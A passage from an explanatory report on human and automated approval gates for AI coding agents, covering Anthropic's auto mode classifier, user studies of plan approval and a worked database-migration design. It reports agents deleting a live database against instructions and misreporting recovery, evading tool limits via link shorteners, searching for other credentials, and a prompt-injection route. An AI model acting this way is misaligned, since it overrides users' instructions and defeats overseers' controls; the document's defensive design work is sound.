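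Six cases are too few to say how strong this dependence is. If all 1,053 cases are statistically independent, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the true rate behind 6 in 116 could be from about 2% to 11%. By the THERP formula, that puts the degree of dependence between about 0.2 (a little above "moderate") and almost 0.9 (close to "complete"). But if many testers saw the same few commands, the cases are not independent, and one especially confusing command could account for much of the gap.

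Adding a person behind the classifier would help little, mainly because the person catches few dangerous commands, and less because the two tend to miss the same ones. The person's six catches would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's misses were independent of the classifier's, the share would still have been only 90.5%.

Letting users overrule the classifier's blocks could do real damage. If users answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier had stopped. They might well be more careful with a rare request that comes with a warning, but the experiment did not test this.

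### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. The rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because the record would look much the same whether or not they checked, as with signatures for valves that are almost always in the right position.

Stronger evidence comes from users who have arranged not to be asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, many people are no longer asked before the agent runs the commands most able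 to do harm. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. Like accident investigations, these reports can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

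Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably right, since users have to read at least some of a plan to object to its approach. But they may reject a plan because they would have done the job another way, even if they found no mistake in it.

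In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working, and the answers support that reading. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to mainly check whether the agent is doing the job they had in mind, and a plan is the natural place to check that.

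### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence about harm comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

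These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag one auto mode session in 100 but only one manual session in 300. Serious harm would then occur in about 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions and 21 of every 100,000 manual sessions. Auto mode would have no advantage, even though the published percentages would be the same. Nobody outside the company can tell which mode had more harm overall without knowing the share of sessions flagged in each.

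Users also chose their own mode. A developer working on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Someone who doesn't know the tool well may leave the default setting alone. Some manual sessions may also have included commands that ran under a broad allow-rule, so no person saw them. Those commands would still count against manual approval as people use it, but they wouldn't show how well a person who reads the prompt catches problems.

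### Testers with nothing to lose

The experiment avoids most of these problems because both checks judged the same commands. Its weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to protect, since they were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study. They were also presumably paid to complete the tasks. A developer whose own data is at risk might check commands more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful too, but they did not know that their approvals were being studied.

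Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and agents that don't stop for approval get more done. The company says its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands from the experiment, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands suited the classifier.

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The hired testers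 had much less of this advantage because they were doing assigned tasks, so the experiment may understate what people can add on their own projects.

Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised users to review changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if users review changes very differently from the way the testers did.

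In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but objected that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. People missed 86% of them, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one under manual approval before more got through. An agent that runs unattended for hours does attempt more commands, but probably not eight times as many dangerous ones for the same work.

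Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic reported that, in tests it had commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a helper program that steals data, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. A person asked to approve the command would be no better able to stop it, because the command would show only the helper's harmless name. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

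Anthropic has made auto mode the default on every plan for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Approving a plan

Researchers who don't sell a classifier have also studied how people judge agents' work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half could approve or change each action during execution. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

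The published figures imply that participants who could not edit distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so on average their answers did not distinguish between the two.

Some of that trust was reasonable. He and colleagues rated a plan for paying off a credit card as flawed, yet when the assistant carried it out with no help, the result was correct 78% of the time. A plan for two currency exchanges is a clearer test of misplaced trust. It put both exchanges into one step, and because the assistant could take only one action per step, it left one out every time. Between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted it anyway. To spot the flaw, they had to remember a rule from the tutorial, which is hard for someone new to the tool.

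Letting people edit the plans made the average plan slightly worse. On a five-point scale, editing raised the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 but lowered the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the assistant then worked alone, its success rate on an alarm-setting task fell from 95% to 75%. Letting a verifier move valves herself creates the same problem, because she puts some correctly set valves in the wrong position.

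Checking each action clearly helped in only one task, a trip to Japan. The assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and reviewing the plan could not have caught this error because the plan was correct. About 6% of the trips came out right when nobody checked the actions, compared with 23% when people could step in. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a model already old in 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the participants' difficulty in judging a plausible plan may well persist.

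The way a plan is presented can improve the review. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan. This reduced their overreliance on the AI without adding to their mental load, and it worked better than asking what would happen if a step changed. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

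### Approving everyday actions and finished work

People did much better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant's 18 actions included 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and let through 94% of those the task required.

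Approval rates varied widely between actions. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the trip only 21%. Many people would probably welcome the call, so approving it is hardly a failure of attention. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

In a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18, though it should have done better if fatigue were the main problem. Eighteen short prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from filtering prompts over a full working day.

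A third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions to be made when the agent asked. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which weakens the comparison, but like the Claude Code users, they preferred to keep the right to decide and then mostly said yes.

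People do little better when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Relying on passed tests is also common outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

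Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the speed of the decline is very uncertain.

A better display can make people more confident in their judgments without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that an agent had found on the web, using either a plain record of the agent's steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident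 about the wrong answers they accepted, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the plain record. In an earlier round of the research, participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

| Study | What people judged | Share that was faulty or unrequested | Share of those that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
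| Anthropic | Shell commands | One command per session | 14% |
| He and colleagues | Plans for everyday tasks | Half | About 13% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with hidden defects | A third, and another third failed visibly | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found on the web | Half | 54% |
| Yan | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 60% |

In all of these studies, people approved a large share of what they should have stopped, but detection rates varied. Faults were rare in Anthropic's study, which may partly explain its low rate, since people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Rarity can't explain the equally low rate in He and colleagues' experiment, where half the plans were flawed. In both studies, the fault was probably hard to see in the text on the screen. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, the prompt explicitly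 described the proposed action, a public post about the trip, and participants only had to decide whether they wanted it.

Knowing the risks may not make experienced developers review agents' actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high (61%) even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. These habits are self-reported, and developers who know more about the risks may also be more honest about how they work. However, developers who read the line-by-line changes to the code reported approving destructive commands and access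 to secrets without close review less often than others did.

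## Choosing which steps of an AI agent's plan need approval

People who have to approve every command miss most of the dangerous ones, so a company that runs agents has to choose the steps where a person's attention will do the most good. Nuclear plants made a similar choice when they decided which valves needed a second check. Their criteria translate into five questions about each step of a plan:

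- What happens if the step is wrong?
- Can someone undo it?
- Would the error show at once?
- Can someone check the result afterwards?
- Does a later step depend on it?

The answers point to a control.

| What the answers show | Control |
|---|---|
| An error costs little and is easy to undo | No gate |
| An error matters, and a program can compare the result with a written limit | Automated check |
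| An error is silent but correctable, and finding it takes judgment or another source of information | Independent verification afterwards |
| Harm starts immediately, or the finished state does not show how the agent did the step | Concurrent verification |
| The step ends the chance to correct earlier errors | Hold point before it |

Published schemes tend to use fewer criteria. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then block some actions and allow others, and a person decides the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent read and search freely, notify the user of recoverable actions, and wait for approval before irreversible ones. These schemes are easy to apply because they classify each action separately, but they can go wrong. The guide classifies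 sending an email as recoverable, although nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. It also allows every read operation without approval, even when a later deletion depends on what the agent read.

### Moving a customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server, redirect traffic there and delete the old copy. The agent proposes twelve steps.

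| Step | If it goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the programs that use the old database | A program missing from the list keeps using the old server | Independent verification |
| 2. Create the new server | The agent deletes it and starts again | No gate |
| 3. Set who can connect to it | Strangers can read customer data once it arrives | Automated check before step 5 |
| 4. Create empty tables | The copy usually fails with an error message | No gate |
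| 5. Copy the data | Records are missing, but the original is intact | Automated check |
| 6. Send new changes from the old server to the new one | The new copy falls behind | Automated check |
| 7. Compare the two copies | Missing data goes unnoticed | Independent verification |
| 8. Test the company's software on the new server | Customers find the faults instead | Automated check |
| 9. Redirect traffic | Customers see errors or place orders in the wrong database | Concurrent verification |
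| 10. Watch for errors and for connections to the old server | The company misses a late warning | Automated check |
| 11. Delete the old copy | Anything missing from the new copy is lost | Hold point before it |
| 12. Cancel the old server | The agent cancels the new one by mistake | The same hold point, and a lock on the new server |

Programs are better than people at counting records or measuring how far one server lags behind another, so most of the middle steps need only an automated check. A mistake in the connection rules is harmless while the server is empty, but once the server holds data, the mistake could let a stranger make a copy that nobody can take back.

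The list of programs can be incomplete, even though building it looks like the safest step because the agent only reads. If the agent searches only the company's main code, it will miss a monthly billing program that another team keeps elsewhere. A reviewer can't see that omission by reading the list, so the verifier should start from the old server's connection log, going back far enough to include a billing run.

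The comparison can fail in a similar way. If the agent's script takes its list of tables from the new server, it never checks for a table that the agent failed to copy, and every count matches. A separately written program that starts from the old server's tables would find the missing table. The verifier need not be a person, and if it is a program, nobody has to read customers' private records.

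An engineer needs to be present for the redirect, because customers could place hundreds of orders in the wrong database before a later check found the mistake. The engineer looks up the new server's address before seeing the agent's command, confirms that the addresses match, and watches the error rate while the agent makes the switch. Switching back is easy only for the first few minutes, because after that the new server holds orders that the old one lacks. The redirect therefore has to wait for the verified list and the second comparison.

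### Why the hold point belongs before the deletion

If the twelve steps take 150 commands and a person has to approve each one, the request to delete the old database comes after well over 100 others. Even a fresh reviewer could not tell from the prompt whether to approve it, because the command is the same whether the new copy is complete or half empty.

At a hold point, the reviewer checks the state of the two databases instead. The second comparison should have passed, and no program should still be connecting to the old server. While the old copy exists, the company can use it to restore missing tables and repair damaged records, whichever step caused them. It can't do this after the deletion, so one careful check just beforehand can catch errors from many earlier steps.

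*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives a factor for how much damage spreads through a plan. The factor is 1 when the actions are independent and (n + 1)/2 when each of n actions depends on the one before. For twelve steps in a strict chain, it is 6.5. One way to read this is that an error at an average step spoils six or seven steps, including that one. The database plan is not a strict chain, so its factor would be lower. The average also doesn't show when the damage occurs. For example, a billing program missing from the list causes no trouble until the redirect.

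### Rearranging the plan to need fewer gates

Some hold points are necessary only because of the order in which the agent does things. Suppose that before deleting the old database, the agent backs it up, stores the backup where the agent cannot delete it, and restores it to a spare server to prove that it works. A mistaken deletion can then be reversed in a few hours. An automated check is now enough before the deletion, and the hold point moves to when someone destroys the backup, the last copy of the old database. By then, the company may have run for months without needing it.

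The agent can also delay deleting the old copy after the redirect and block all connections to it for 35 days. The forgotten billing program then fails with an error message at its next monthly run, and someone can restore its access. A two-week delay might end before that run. The delay makes a silent error visible, but the company has to pay for two servers and keep customer data in two places, which increases the risk of theft.

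The company can also make the redirect easier to undo. For the first day, the new server sends every change back to the old one, so traffic can return without losing orders. A program can then switch traffic back if errors pass a set limit, without an engineer watching. With all three changes, and with programs making both comparisons, the plan needs human approval only once, before the company deletes the last old copy.

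### Approving the plan or approving its steps

Someone reading the whole plan can notice that the deletion comes before the comparison, which no single command would show. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, raises as an open question whether to assess an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do.

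Approving a plan can also authorize more than the reviewer realizes. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user accepts a plan by choosing whether the agent will carry it out in auto mode or with the user approving each edit. If the user started the session with the option to turn off permission checks, the auto mode choice is replaced by one that runs the plan with no further prompts.

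A sound plan can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer approves the database plan on Monday, and the agent reaches the redirect on Wednesday. On Tuesday, another team starts a refund program that writes to the old server. The agent follows the approved plan exactly, and the refunds go into a database the agent is about to delete. Plan approval can leave days for such changes to happen. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a smaller version of this problem, in which something changes between an agent's check of its surroundings and its next action.

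The remedy is to check again just before acting. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a system for agents that use websites. Before each step, Veer rechecks the live page to confirm that the step's conditions hold. If a result differs from what the plan predicted, Veer replaces the remaining steps with new ones. The database agent could likewise repeat its search for connected programs before the redirect and before the deletion.

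Agents also depart from sound plans. Of the user reports collected for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user, while 0.5% described an agent failing to adapt when circumstances changed. Users may simply notice departures more easily because they have the plan to compare against. Either way, someone or something has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan.

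Sending every small change back for approval would recreate the flood of prompts. A plan should go back when a change alters the answers to the five questions, for example when:

- the agent adds a step that deletes, exposes or sends data, or moves such a step ahead of its check;
- the agent wants to use a different server or account, or needs wider permissions;
- a check fails, or the agent proposes to loosen a limit, such as accepting 40 missing records;
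- a fact behind the plan changes, such as the list of programs;
- the cost or duration passes a limit in the plan.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also treats unusual behavior as a reason to call a person. An agent should need new approval if it rewrites its plan from scratch, because the new plan may have little in common with the old one, but not if it retries a failed copy or adds disk space. The reviewer can skip steps that the agent has already finished and someone has checked.

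### How many gates a reviewer can handle

The work adds up quickly when many agents run at once. Suppose a company has 40 agents that each complete a plan like this one every day. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 150 commands, at 10 seconds each | 6,000 | 16.7 hours |
| Original plan: two verifications and a hold at 10 minutes each, and 20 minutes for the redirect | 160 | 33.3 hours |
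| Rearranged plan: one 10-minute hold | 40 | 6.7 hours |

The original plan takes twice as long as approving every command because people are actually checking. If the company staffs it for only 17 hours, reviewers will have to rush or skip something. The rearranged plan barely fits into one person's day.

The review load also depends on how well the system picks cases for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A buyer comparing only accuracy would not expect that difference.

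Adding approval gates can lower the number of dangerous actions that people catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. An automated guard scored 125 actions for risk and selected which to send to this reviewer. When the guard sent all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

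For example, suppose 5 of 100 actions are dangerous, and the guard picks out 20 actions, including 4 of the 5. Turan's reviewer catches all four, or 80% of the dangerous actions. If the guard sends all 100 in random order, the reviewer also sees the fifth, but average reliability falls to about 56%, so the reviewer catches fewer than three of the five on average.

An attacker can use the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the guard sent most routine actions for review, but never when it sent about a quarter of them.

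These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and nobody has yet fitted one to data from real reviewers of agents' actions. Real reviewers also miss things when they are fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. The simulation is a good reason to measure reviewers' capacity, but a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

When only suspicious actions are sent to a person, most of the flags can still be false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 6,000 daily commands, it raises about 60 false alarms a day. If three of the commands are dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of such commands, only about one flag in 23 is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) nevertheless favors targeted review, citing a comparison in which it improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything. That figure comes from one kind of misbehavior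 at one false-alarm rate.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company slows the work, pauses its less important agents or adds reviewers, rather than letting reviewers rush through a backlog.

### What organizations require now

Large vendors already use different controls for different risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Requiring the user to watch resembles concurrent verification. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user to approve an action or hand over control so the user can change its details.

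Claude Code's auto mode blocks production migrations, changes to internet addresses and the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create in the session, unless the user has clearly approved the action. It would therefore probably stop the database agent at the redirect and the deletion. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, so "You can delete things" would not be enough. The approval normally covers only that one action.

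Engineers add their own rules for approving an agent's actions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes building a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action himself when an agent works on production systems. Other organizations are handing approvals to software. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that GitHub's Copilot can now approve proposed code changes as well as review them.

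Whether Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes is disputed. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for Amazon's retail technology, planned to have senior engineers sign off on such changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that it had no such requirement, and in its own statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

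Other reports describe extra review that depends on which system an engineer is changing. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers need two reviews before deploying a change. These reports could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra reviews apply to all engineers, whether or not they use AI.

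Choosing steps by the system they affect would also be better. Amazon says only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the outage involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice it had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied, but a rule for critical systems would apply wherever the engineer got the idea. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki might still have approved the change.

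Amazon has confirmed one new rule, mandatory peer review for production access, which it introduced after a brief interruption to a cost-reporting service in December 2025. It blamed the interruption on badly configured access controls, not on AI.

### The case for automated gates

The strongest argument for replacing most human gates with a classifier is that it checks the thousandth command as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier also caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did. It also lets agents work longer without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude now runs nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic says that, in internal use, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 computing units and from deleting training jobs that were still running.

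A few steps could cause too much harm to leave their approval to a classifier that sometimes fails. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic cases that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to attack it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

The deletion also poses a more specific problem, because Claude Code leaves out the results of earlier commands when it sends an action to its classifier. This prevents hostile text in those results from influencing the decision, but the classifier's input may then show that the agent compared the two databases and not that the comparison failed. A company can fix this by supplying the result separately, or by using a simple program to block the deletion until the comparison has passed and the backup has worked. Such a program is better than a human approver for checking those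 two conditions.

Whether to add a human reviewer as well depends on what the reviewer would catch. Suppose one deletion in 500 is wrong and would cost $1 million, and a ten-minute review costs $15. A reviewer who catches only 14% of the errors saves $280 per deletion on average. But suppose a classifier has already stopped 89% of the errors. If the reviewer catches 5% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did, the saving is only $11, less than the review costs. A reviewer who catches a third of the remaining errors saves about $73. For a routine command that goes wrong once in 10,000 times and costs $500 to fix, even a perfect reviewer saves only five cents, while a ten-second look costs 25 cents.

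A person at the last hold point is therefore worth having mainly when they know something the automated checks don't cover. For example, the company's lawyers may need the old database for a court case, in which case deleting it would be a mistake even if every comparison passed and every connection was closed.

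## Building an approval gate that works as a check

In the original twelve-step plan for moving the customer database from server db-41 to db-47, the agent stops before step 11 and asks to delete the old copy. The company backs up db-41 every night, but nobody has ever tried to restore one of those backups, so the deletion may be permanent. The request reaches the engineer on duty at three in the afternoon.

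### Keeping the credential from the agent

The agent should not hold any password or access token that can delete db-41. Its account can read and copy the data. A small separate program, here called the release service, holds the permission to delete and uses it only after the engineer approves. If the agent misreads its instructions, or loses track of them during a long run, and tries to delete db-41 itself, the command fails.

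A written instruction to wait is much weaker. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Replit then separated the databases its agents work on during development from the ones customers use. Removing the agent's ability to delete live data is more dependable than repeating the instruction.

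More recent models also get around restrictions. Anthropic reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude models reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't tell how common the incidents were.

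The link shorteners gave the same pages different addresses, so the limits presumably depended on the address as the agent wrote it. A gate that looks for the word "delete" in a command would have the same flaw. There are many ways to destroy a database without using that word, but none of them works if the agent doesn't have the credential.

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in its report, but this is a modest test because the company already knew about those cases.

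An agent with a restricted account can still bypass the approval gate if it can find other credentials. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. These often contain database passwords, so whoever sets up the gate should search them before the agent can.

They should also test the lock, because a configuration mistake could leave it open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. To test the lock on db-41, they can create an empty database with the same permissions and try to delete it from the agent's account. If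 that works, the gate depends entirely on the agent's cooperation.

### Approving one action in one situation

"Delete the old database" is too vague to approve. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. The engineer's approval therefore needs to record:

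- the exact command, with the permanent identifier of db-41, because people reuse names;
- the version of the plan it belongs to;
- the facts she relied on, such as the time of the last successful comparison and the absence of connections;
- her name, and the time at which the approval expires.

The release service stores a hash of the command, a short code that changes if even one character of the command does. Just before the deletion, the service computes the hash again and stops if the two differ. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can similarly deny an action if a user's own script changes it after the server has reviewed it.

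An approved command can go out of date, just as an approved plan can. If a colleague reconnects a billing program to db-41 ten minutes after the approval, the hash stays the same, so the release service also has to repeat the checks on the engineer's list. It cancels the approval if any result has changed. The new connection may be harmless, but she has to judge that after seeing the new information.

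A few seconds still pass between the last check and the deletion. To prevent changes during that time, the release service can block all connections to db-41, run the checks, and delete the database only if they pass. If they fail, it removes the block and reports the result.

The approval should expire after perhaps 30 minutes, even if every recorded fact still holds, because automated checks won't detect a later call from the company's lawyers asking for the data. Each approval should also work only once, because Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of a new one.

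Approving by accident should be hard. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but while a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it. Anthropic's documentation tells users who only want to switch modes to press Escape first. A prompt for a shell command may also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so one keystroke approves the command and changes who reviews later commands. These shortcuts are convenient for everyday coding, but before the deletion, the engineer should have to type the identifier of db-41, and her answer should approve nothing else.

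### Pausing the run, and what silence means

The engineer may answer in ten minutes or leave the request until morning. Agent software can handle the delay by saving the run to storage, including the conversation, the finished steps and the pending action, and loading it again when she answers. LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, works this way and will wait indefinitely. When it resumes, it reruns the interrupted step from the start, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If the step emails customers about maintenance and then asks for approval, each customer will get two emails. Putting the approval request in its own step is safer.

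A resumed agent also works from old information. Its saved conversation may include a comparison that passed yesterday, which is another reason for the release service to run the checks itself.

An approval gate should treat the absence of an answer as a refusal. Claude Code denies an action if the server's safety check times out or returns unreadable results. In unattended runs that start in manual mode, it denies every action that needs approval unless someone has arranged a way to approve it. The group at the Livermore fume hood instead took the absence of an objection as permission.

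Waiting does little harm at the deletion gate, because the company only pays for two servers for another night. It could do much more harm during the redirect in step 9, because customers' orders will go into two databases if the agent freezes with half the traffic moved. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which state is safe, probably the one with all traffic back on the old server, and make a timeout return the system to it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

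### What the engineer sees first

An agent will usually explain its request, perhaps by writing that the old database is backed up and no longer in use. An engineer who reads this before checking the facts is making a primed check, like the nurse whose colleague tells her what is in the syringe. A better screen shows the agent's explanation only after the engineer has looked up the facts herself.

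| | Screen with the agent's summary | Screen that asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "The old customer database" | She finds the server in the company's inventory and types its identifier |
| Backup | "Backed up last night" | She opens the backup system and enters the time of the last backup and whether anyone has restored it |
| Expected effect | "No impact on customers" | She enters how many tables will disappear and which programs still connect |
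| The agent's command and reasons | Visible from the start | Visible after she has entered her findings |
| Her decision | Approve or refuse | Approve or refuse, with any differences marked |

Suppose the agent's command would delete db-47 by mistake. With the summary, she reads "the old customer database" and then has to notice one wrong digit in a long command. With the other screen, she has already typed db-41, so a program can point out the mismatch even if she suspects nothing. The two independent calculations that DOE requires before a reactor startup work in much the same way.

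If the inventory has the two servers swapped, she and the agent will still agree on db-47, so at least one of her checks should use live information. The new server should have a steady stream of connections and the old one none, so heavy traffic on the server listed as old would reveal the mistake.

She should read the agent's explanation after entering her own findings about the databases but before deciding. It may include a problem she missed, such as two damaged tables that would not copy.

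This screen turns a ten-second approval into a ten-minute check, so it makes sense only for a few steps. The argument for it also comes mostly from hospitals, power plants and laboratory experiments. A company that adopts it should measure whether its own approvers catch more errors.

### A second AI model as the verifier

A model can make the same checks in seconds and without lapses from boredom, but it too can be influenced by what it reads. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions. The company thinks the agent's framing may have influenced it, or the longer record may have been harder to read. When given only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

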